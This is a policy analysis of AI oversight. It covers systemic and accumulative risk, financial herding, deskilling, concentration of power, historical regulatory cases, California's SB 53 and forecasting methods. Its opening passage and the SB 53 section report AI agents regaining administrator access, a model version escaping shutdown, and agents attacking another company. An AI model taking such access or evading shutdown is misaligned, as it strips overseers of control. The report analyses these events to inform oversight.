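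That willingness to end their own runs is less reassuring because the group's work could outlast its members. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the shutdown of the research model's family was finished by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

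The disagreement depends largely on whether people can keep some checks independent of the systems being checked. If AI does most of the research but separate teams control the monitors, the records and the power to shut systems down, a flawed model would have to defeat several barriers at once. If the same family of models builds and runs every barrier, one flaw could weaken them all. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that an AI system would use that opportunity to resist control, but in the intrusion, agents did find and combine weaknesses that the people responsible for them had missed.

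## Could systemic harm build up without a single disaster?

Systemic harm could build up through many small changes that each seem tolerable. Banks come to rely on the same few AI models, employers hire fewer beginners, and staff forget how to do their work without AI. Eventually, an ordinary shock could break a service that would once have survived it, or people could find that they can no longer correct the systems they depend on. The early stages are visible in 2026, but the later ones are still theoretical. Weak oversight of frontier developers explains only part of the problem, and much of the remedy lies in financial, labour and competition policy.

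### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

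Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse, and some are self-reinforcing. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, governments respond with more of it.

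Systemic harm includes less severe events than existential catastrophe, such as a payment system failing for a month and then recovering, but it can build up in the same way. Suppose a payment system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and each new dependence on AI doubles that chance. After five new dependences, the chance is 32%. An official could reasonably approve the first because it adds only one percentage point, but the fifth adds 16. Even then, the system would probably get through the next year, and its managers might conclude that nothing was wrong.

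Systemic harm can also build up and become lasting without any collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gradual and permanent loss of people's ability to challenge important decisions and change the goals that AI serves. On this account, handing a task to AI becomes dangerous when nobody can reverse the decision. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights, for example, has lost little if the council can still replace the system.

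### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Competition pushes organisations to use it. A company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't.
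3. In the economy, people lose wages and influence over what companies do. In culture, AI produces much of what they read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In the state, AI takes over administration, so governments need less cooperation from citizens.
4. These losses reinforce one another. People with little economic power find it harder to influence the government that could have protected their jobs.
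5. Institutions may still run efficiently, but they stop serving people, who no longer have the means to correct them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with autonomous agents. If the people in those teams let AI's judgement replace their own, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it. Following AI's advice isn't harmful in itself.

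### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work and consent. If governments and companies have other lasting reasons to serve people, then people could lose economic importance without losing control.

Supporters of the claim often point to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that a government funded mainly by AI companies would similarly lose its incentive to look after citizens. It exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, because both governments spend oil money on public services and jobs. But they give citizens little political power, which fits the argument.

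Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them if people build them early enough. That would be a reason to settle how to tax AI and share its benefits while most people still have bargaining power.

Retired people are another counterexample. Governments support them even though they no longer work, partly because they vote. But governments respect election results partly because soldiers, police and officials might refuse to serve one that didn't. If AI did those jobs, a government could ignore the results more easily. The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but more convincing for a state that could govern and use force without many people.

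*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners are still in control, however bad that may be for everyone else. A supporter could reply that even if every system obeyed its owner, competition between the owners could produce a society none of them wanted. The two sides also disagree about how widely people would own shares in an AI economy and how well states could tax it.

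In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows the process. People who are losing their jobs or freedom tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike partly over AI. Countries would also respond differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. For example, the EU's stronger employment protection might absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.

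This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a government with AI-run surveillance might suppress protest more easily. Resistance could also cause systemic harm, because Jedlička expects that people's anticipation of powerful AI might cause major conflict before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

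### Why banks might all sell at once

Finance is a useful test case for harm that builds up gradually because economists have studied many crises that developed this way. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) concludes that AI could either stabilize the financial system or make it more dangerous, depending partly on the severity of the shock and the AI's goals.

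A bank usually tries to maximize profit within its risk limits, but in a crisis it cares mainly about surviving. Danielsson (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that the bank must then choose whether to stay or run. If it stays, it keeps its assets and may even buy more, which steadies the market, whereas running means selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding from others.

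A simple example shows why the choice depends on other banks. Suppose selling now costs a bank 2, while holding on costs 20 if a crisis follows and nothing if it doesn't. The bank does better by selling if it puts the chance of a crisis above 2/20, or 10%. Let *x* be the share of other banks it expects to sell, and suppose that

chance of crisis = 4% + 30% × *x*

If the bank expects no other bank to sell, the chance is 4% and the bank holds. If it expects more than 20% of the others to sell, the chance rises above 10% and the bank sells too. After the same shock, either every bank holds or every bank sells, and both outcomes are stable.

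Banks are more likely to make the same choice when they use similar models. Danielsson expects most financial institutions to use the same few models, because few companies can afford to build the best ones. The models would respond to a signal in the same way and at the same time. They wouldn't need to communicate, because one bank's selling lowers prices and the other banks' systems can treat the fall as new information. With few buyers left, prices drop further than the original shock justified.

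Speed matters because the first to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion, respectively. Danielsson thinks AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which may be too fast for a central bank to help.

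The prospect of help can prevent a run. In the example, suppose banks expect an emergency loan that would cut the cost of holding through a crisis from 20 to 10. A bank then sells only if it puts the chance of a crisis above 20%, which means expecting more than 53% of the others to sell. If the market moves before the loan can arrive, that 53% threshold falls back to 20%. AI could therefore cause a run by correctly predicting that help would come too late.

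Reliance on a few suppliers also makes problems harder to see. A faulty model could fail at many banks at once, like the one shared by 100 hospitals. Financial supervisors may have to use the same models as the banks, and would then miss the same dangers. If every bank and supervisor reported that the system was safe, their agreement would look like strong evidence even though all the reports relied on the same model.

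Officials might not be able to stop such a crisis by switching off the AI. Exchanges can suspend trading, but Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability* that institutions may depend on AI to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents.

The state of the financial system can matter more than the size of the shock. A cyberattack that would be an expensive nuisance on a calm day could have deepened the crisis in October 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. An attacker can also wait until the system is under stress, because the signs are public. Danielsson warns that each time the system absorbs an attack, people become more convinced that attacks of that size are manageable.

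### What regulators have observed

Investment funds with similar trading strategies herded before modern AI. In August 2007, funds that used the same computer-driven strategies sold together and suffered heavy losses. But no regulator has reported a run caused by today's AI models, and the faster crises that Danielsson and Uthemann describe come from a game-theoretic model.

Some of the conditions for systemic harm are already in place. According to Danielsson, the departments that manage banks' cash are among the largest users of AI in banking. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning* reports that three cloud companies provide 73% of the AI infrastructure used by financial firms. It also reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did not think firms had yet adopted AI in ways that threatened the whole system. But the committee's *Record of the Financial Policy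 Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The Bank of England is running simulations to test whether AI agents would herd when they trade, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By July it was more worried about AI overall, but mainly because of cyberattacks and technical breakdowns. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* quotes it as seeing "a significant increase" in the danger from these.

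The lack of observed herding is only mildly reassuring, because regulators may be unable to see it develop. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that market correlations were among the hardest risks to track, partly because of missing data.

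Weak oversight of frontier developers is not the main cause of herding. A model could pass every safety test, work exactly as intended and still advise every bank to sell on the same morning. The remedy is mostly financial policy. Supervisors can require banks to hold more cash and test how their systems respond to one another, and central banks can prepare to lend faster. The FSB has finalised 12 recommended practices for financial firms that use AI. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes the draft as covering governance, AI risk management, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Careful management at each bank helps, but it can't by itself prevent harm from many banks making the same sensible choice.

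Cyberattacks on banks are different because frontier models can make attackers more capable, so both financial policy and oversight of developers matter. In a letter published on 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models and asked financial firms to prepare for recovery (FSB, 2026).

Borrowing to invest in AI could also cause a crisis without any model malfunctioning, so testing frontier models would not reduce this risk. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, quotes Bailey's concern that debt is interacting with high share prices and with investments that AI and technology companies make in one another. Danielsson considers this a systemic risk mainly if banks hold AI debt that supervisors can't easily see, because bank losses can disrupt lending and payments.

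### Displacement of workers

The clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs is among young people. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the researchers behind a long-running Stanford study, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap exists without a general spike in job losses, judging by their paper's title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

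The 19% figure compares employment between groups, and doesn't mean that one young worker in five was laid off. For example, if employment fell by 11% in the exposed group and grew by 10% among their peers, the gap would be 19% (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Employers can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without laying anyone off.

Job losses become systemic if they are large and fast enough to disrupt other parts of the economy. Unemployed people may stop repaying loans, while governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits. A gap in one age group is far from that scale, and from the 40% loss in Kasirzadeh's story. It fits the early part of a gradual process, but also a limited change that soon levels off.

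Oversight of frontier developers would do little to prevent job displacement, because employers replace workers with AI when it does the job well. An inspector looking for dangerous abilities would have no reason to block a model for being good at accounting. The remedies are mainly in labour and tax policy, such as retraining, income support and taxes that don't favour machines over workers. Oversight could still give officials more time to prepare if it let them learn what models can do before release.

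### Loss of skill

People can keep their jobs and still lose the ability to do them without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before it was introduced. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed, and it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

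Loss of skill could turn a temporary failure into a lasting one. After NotPetya, Maersk kept most of its cargo moving because staff could do the work by hand. A company whose staff had never learned to do so would have had to stop, and the missing skill wouldn't have affected its results until then.

AI's reliability in normal times makes this worse. Danielsson observes that it leads people to trust AI more, although AI has learned least about rare crises. People may therefore stop practising the decisions that will most need their own judgement. The hiring gap could add to the problem, because hiring fewer beginners now would leave fewer experienced staff in the 2030s.

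People would lose practice even if frontier developers made models that performed flawlessly on every test. Hospitals, employers and professional bodies are better placed than developers to address this. They can hold regular drills without AI, train beginners even in work a machine could do, and refuse to certify people who can't do the job unaided. These measures take time and money every year, and their benefit may never be visible, so competing firms will be tempted to skip them unless a regulator requires them.

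### Concentration of power

A few companies could gain power over both the economy and the government, because many firms would depend on their models and governments would need them for defence, administration and economic growth. Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" in the United States, in which large technology companies, their investors and government agencies can influence lawmakers. A government that depends on a developer may hesitate to fine it or order it to stop.

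Open-weight models limit a supplier's control over its customers, but Danielsson notes that developers train them on much the same data as closed models. Both kinds of model may therefore make similar mistakes.

Competition policy can address part of the concentration. Regulators can block mergers and exclusive contracts, and require suppliers to let customers move their data and tools to competitors. Breaking up the developers would be riskier because it would add competitors at the frontier, and in the race model from Armstrong and colleagues, five hostile teams take fewer precautions than two. Making it easier to switch suppliers would reduce dependence without adding frontier competitors.

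Lack of oversight contributes more directly to concentration of power than to the other two channels. A developer can keep its best model for its own use, and a competition regulator that looks only at products on sale would not know how far ahead the company was. If the model could do most AI research, its owner might get so far ahead that rivals and governments could not catch up. Outsiders would need the right to inspect unreleased models to detect this early. They would also need the authority to act on what they found while the company still depended on others for money, chips and electricity.

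## Would more oversight reduce the harm, and at what cost?

More oversight would probably reduce some of the harm, but only if officials have information that developers don't control and act on it in time. The historical evidence is mixed. Derivatives and leaded petrol did great damage while officials could do little about them. But the early commercial internet flourished under light rules, and two airliners crashed after a powerful agency had approved their design. AI laws are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent. They could also delay useful products, protect large companies or give governments too much power.

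### Over-the-counter derivatives, 2000–2008

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether over-the-counter derivatives needed more rules. These are contracts that two parties arrange privately instead of trading on an exchange, and their value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Other senior officials opposed her, and in December 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from oversight by federal market regulators.

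Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had no complete record of who owed what to whom in derivatives contracts, and little power to limit the risks. The contracts' face value, which is far more than anyone could lose on them, grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had used derivatives to guarantee about $79 billion of mortgage-related investments without keeping enough cash to pay. When those investments lost value, banks demanded money that AIG didn't have. The US government committed more than $180 billion to keep the failure from spreading.

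The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, though four of its ten members rejected the majority's account. Bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses even without the derivatives. A federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had authority over the whole AIG group but missed the danger. The lack of oversight probably made the crisis worse, but more legal powers would have helped only if officials had used them well.

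Derivatives are easier to oversee than AI because a contract states who owes what. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments could therefore require firms to report their trades and set aside collateral. Nobody can tell what dangerous abilities a model has by inspecting its weights. No institution can recall a published model either, whereas a central bank can lend to firms that run short of cash.

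### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by the next year workers who made the additive were dying of lead poisoning. The Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. An expert committee then studied the question for a few months, found no good reason for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades, the industry paid the scientists who did most of that research.

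Officials could see workers fall ill, but they couldn't easily see slow harm to the public, and no federal agency had clear power to ban leaded gasoline. Congress granted that power in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The new Environmental Protection Agency made refiners cut the lead in gasoline, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned car exhaust. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. In 2022 McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points.

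Weak oversight was a major cause of this harm, because doctors had warned of the danger before most cars used the fuel, and exposure fell quickly once officials acted. The harm was not systemic, though, because no essential service failed.

The comparison with AI also has limits. Lead's toxicity doesn't change, so research from 1965 was still useful in 1975, while a study of a frontier model can be out of date within months. Officials could also end most of the exposure by controlling a limited number of refineries.

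### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal power to demand design documents for the Boeing 737 MAX, refuse to certify the aircraft and ground it at any time. But it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by itself and relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know about the change. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. That December the FAA estimated in an analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.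 China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

Boeing's design caused the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA missed two chances to prevent deaths, once before certification and once after the first crash. The agency was weak because it relied on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design needed attention. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, since the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer.

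An AI inspector who sees only the records a developer selects would have the same weakness. But the FAA had two advantages that an AI regulator would often lack. It could ground every 737 MAX in the country with one order, and engineers broadly agreed on how a safe airliner should behave.

### The commercial internet of the 1990s

The US government left the commercial internet mostly alone. A 1996 law protected websites from liability for most of what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration urged governments to avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Officials could watch the public web as easily as anyone and prosecute fraud, but nobody needed their permission to launch a website.

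The result was a very useful technology and limited harm at the time. The ILOVEYOU worm spread to millions of computers in May 2000, and investors lost trillions of dollars when internet shares collapsed, but neither event stopped an essential service for long. Some later harms, such as large thefts of personal data, may be partly due to those early choices. It is hard to tell how much, because countries with stricter privacy laws have had them too.

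One of the strictest rules of the period was meant to improve security but left a lasting flaw in software around the world. Until 2000 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies built deliberately weak versions for foreign customers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use the weak versions.

The internet also depended on earlier regulation that required telephone companies to let customers connect their own equipment, including modems. Mistakes did little damage in 1995, when few hospitals or banks relied on the web. Frontier AI is spreading through an economy that already runs on networks, and agents can act on those networks without waiting for a person.

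### California's law in its first year

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers choose their own precautions and publish them, and officials check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines how the state should apply this principle.

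The Carnegie report offers guidance to officials and does not measure whether the law has reduced harm. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say that California needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. The group was close to the institutions it discusses. One writer now works at the state office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic, and one adviser at OpenAI.

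California's incident reporting rules already have a clear gap, since about 700 agents could attack another company without triggering a report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion serious enough to require one. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that loss of control must be reported if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" must also be reported, but the law reserves that term for more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

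ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law also lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, also finds that legislators added and then removed a requirement to hire an outside evaluator. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which whistleblowers the law protects.

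The state has done more with older laws. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, which a court has yet to judge. The case could reveal information and discourage carelessness, but it began four months after the intrusion.

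### Do developers follow their own rules?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has broken this rule at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI promised in May to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and it did publish assessments under a different framework, but the Midas Project replies that this framework doesn't assess loss of control.

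The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For OpenAI, valued at $730 billion, that is like fining a household worth $500,000 about 70 cents. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably matter more to the company than the fine.

Many AI companies' safety frameworks contain few enforceable commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, so commitments much stronger than the current ones appear feasible. The grades involve judgement and cover what companies wrote, not what they did, and several frameworks have changed since.

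Some companies have explained away even a clear promise. In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the example of xAI, whose framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to programming models. Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

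There is less evidence on the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they follow the AI Act. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, compared models from companies that had signed the code with models from companies that hadn't. The signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3, and signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. This is weak evidence about safety, because the comparison mostly reflects differences in documentation, and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for these models.

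### Is resilience better than restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case against restricting frontier models. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but to spread over decades because people and organisations change slowly. Society would have time to adapt, so they think governments should prepare for many kinds of failure. They argue that restricting models creates single points of failure and concentrates power. For example, if only three companies had a dangerous capability and one leaked it, nobody else would be ready.

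*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later restates their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and extends it to AI that improves itself. In a conversation quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan supports the claim that AI diffuses slowly with Altman's figures, which show that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

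Use can also change quickly. Altman published those figures in August 2025 to report that the shares had risen to 7% and 24% after OpenAI launched GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Although a hospital still needs years to reorganise its work around a new tool, a supplier can change the model behind an existing one overnight.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a more serious problem for the argument, because it happened during a test, mostly with a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a form of deployment. The controls they favour, such as monitoring and giving a system no more access than it needs, would probably have helped. But OpenAI would have had to apply most of them internally, and outsiders could neither see nor require them.

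Resilience would be necessary even under strict oversight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years ($1 billion/4⁶). Restricting the most expensive models may therefore only delay wider access to their capabilities, and the delay is useful only if hospitals and banks use it to prepare.

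OpenAI's leaders also argue for resilience. The Los Angeles Times reports that they compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. But governments also set safety standards for the cars themselves and can order recalls.

### Do rules protect large companies?

Complying with rules has a fixed cost that large companies can spread over more sales. If outside audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual sales and 0.02% at one with $50 billion. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* (2026) argues that the largest laboratories are promoting rules that they can afford and open-weight developers can't.

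Critics have a good example in the unpublished White House framework for testing frontier models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the government to publish it.

Publishing the rules would remove the advantage of knowing them first. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does by applying them only to developers with revenue above $500 million. However, a small company can still release a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would close this gap, but small companies would then have to pay to test their models. Public funding could reduce that expense.

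### Would rules delay benefits or move development abroad?

If an AI system could save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it for a year would lead to 10,000 more deaths, and nobody would know which deaths the system would have prevented. The investor Marc Andreessen takes this argument furthest. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines his 2023 manifesto, in which he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and treats regulation as an obstacle to growth.

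Meta cited regulatory uncertainty when it declined to release an advanced model in the EU, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). GovAI notes that other developers have released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. But companies may blame a rule for a decision they would have made anyway for commercial reasons.

How much delay oversight causes depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents causes almost none, while a ban on large training runs could cause a great deal. Weak oversight can cause delays too. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, probably much longer than a proper review of its MCAS flight-control software would have taken before certification.

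Strict rules could also drive developers to a less careful country, which would then have the industry, the tax revenue and the ability to inspect the models. This hasn't happened in California. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the US total, even though SB 53 was in force. But SB 53 is a light law, so this is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict one. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, including one that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

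Moving abroad wouldn't free a company from every rule, because the EU's rules apply to models sold there, wherever they were trained. But a ban on training would apply only in the countries that adopted it, so its success would depend much more on whether China agreed.

### Would oversight give the state too much power?

An agency that can inspect every unreleased model and stop any of them could favour companies that support the government, or keep the best systems for the state. Officials can also cut off access suddenly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US federal government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such an order could protect national security, but it could also deprive a foreign hospital of a tool it relied on.

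Lawmakers can limit the danger by dividing oversight powers. One body could test models while another decides whether to stop them. The second body would have to publish its grounds, allow appeals and set an expiry date for emergency orders. These limits work only if courts and legislatures can resist the government of the day.

The government can still intervene without an AI law, though. It issued the June order when there was no federal law on frontier AI, using existing powers that have few limits written for AI.

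### What separates effective oversight from nominal oversight

| Case | Information independent of the maker | Power to stop | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, 2000–2008 | Little | Little | Acted after the crisis |
| Leaded petrol, 1925–1970 | Little | No clear federal power | Mostly relied on the industry's research |
| Leaded petrol after 1970 | Yes | Yes | Cut exposure quickly, but decades late |
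| 737 MAX | Limited in practice | Yes | Grounded it after the second crash |
| Internet in the 1990s | Yes, for the public web | Only for unlawful conduct | Mostly left it alone |
| SB 53 in 2026 | Limited | No | Used older laws to investigate and sue |

These cases most strongly support giving regulators independent information. Officials who relied on the lead industry's research or Boeing's account of its own software missed dangers that the companies had little reason to stress. The power to stop a product's use also matters, but the FAA had that power and its own estimate of future crashes, and it still waited. An agency needs to decide in advance what evidence will make it act, because it will later be under pressure to wait.

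Someone other than the developer should also set the standard. Gallagher suggests copying financial auditing, in which companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors apply to them. The idea is sensible, but financial auditors have failed too. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and in 2002 Congress created a body to inspect auditors. An AI auditor that the developer chooses and pays would need similar supervision.

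These few cases can't prove that any feature is sufficient, and some technologies, such as the internet, do well without most of them. Better evidence may come from the states. Illinois now requires outside evaluation of frontier models, according to CSIS, and California passed its first framework for independent AI audits in September. Researchers will be able to compare what outside evaluators find with what the companies said about the same models. If evaluators often find serious dangers that the companies left out, the case for mandatory checks will be much stronger. If they rarely do, the cost of those checks will be harder to justify.

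## How can planners weigh this future against governed ones without knowing the odds?

Planners can compare futures without agreeing on the odds. They can look for policies that work acceptably in many futures, estimate how much a policy would change a risk, or calculate how likely danger would have to be for a policy's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. All these methods still rely on judgement, especially about whether oversight would work.

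### Why many planners give no probabilities

The Government Office for Science doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios because it thinks nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes, so more data or calculation can't settle how likely each one is.

Forecasts about AI have also been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of experts on when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for any scenario that is plausible and would have serious consequences. Military planners already do this for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

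Ranking dangers by likelihood can also leave a country preparing for the wrong one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

But planners who refuse to state probabilities still act on them. A ministry that spends its whole budget preparing for Take-Off must think that scenario is more likely or much worse than the others. If it won't give a number, nobody can check whether its spending makes sense.

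### Why detailed stories mislead

The main criticism of scenarios is that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone, which could also happen without an invasion.

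AI scenarios have many such details. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

Each step is likely, but the story has only a 17% chance of coming true.

Defenders of scenarios reply that many different stories can end in the same harm. A payment system could fail because of a criminal, a malfunctioning agent or a faulty update. If four independent stories each had a 17% chance, the chance that at least one came true would be 52%. The stories usually share some steps, which lowers that chance. If all four began with the same step, such as continued fast scaling, and that step had a 70% chance of happening, the chance would be 47%, assuming the stories were otherwise independent.

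Both sides are right about different questions. The probability that *AI 2027* happens as written should be small, because it is the product of the probabilities of each step. Estimating whether payments might fail requires adding up all the ways that could happen, including those nobody has written a story about.

### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

Knowing that a disaster has a 20% chance does little to help an official decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the chance would change if something else happened, such as a new law passing.

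The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of this kind. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert gave these answers:

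| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

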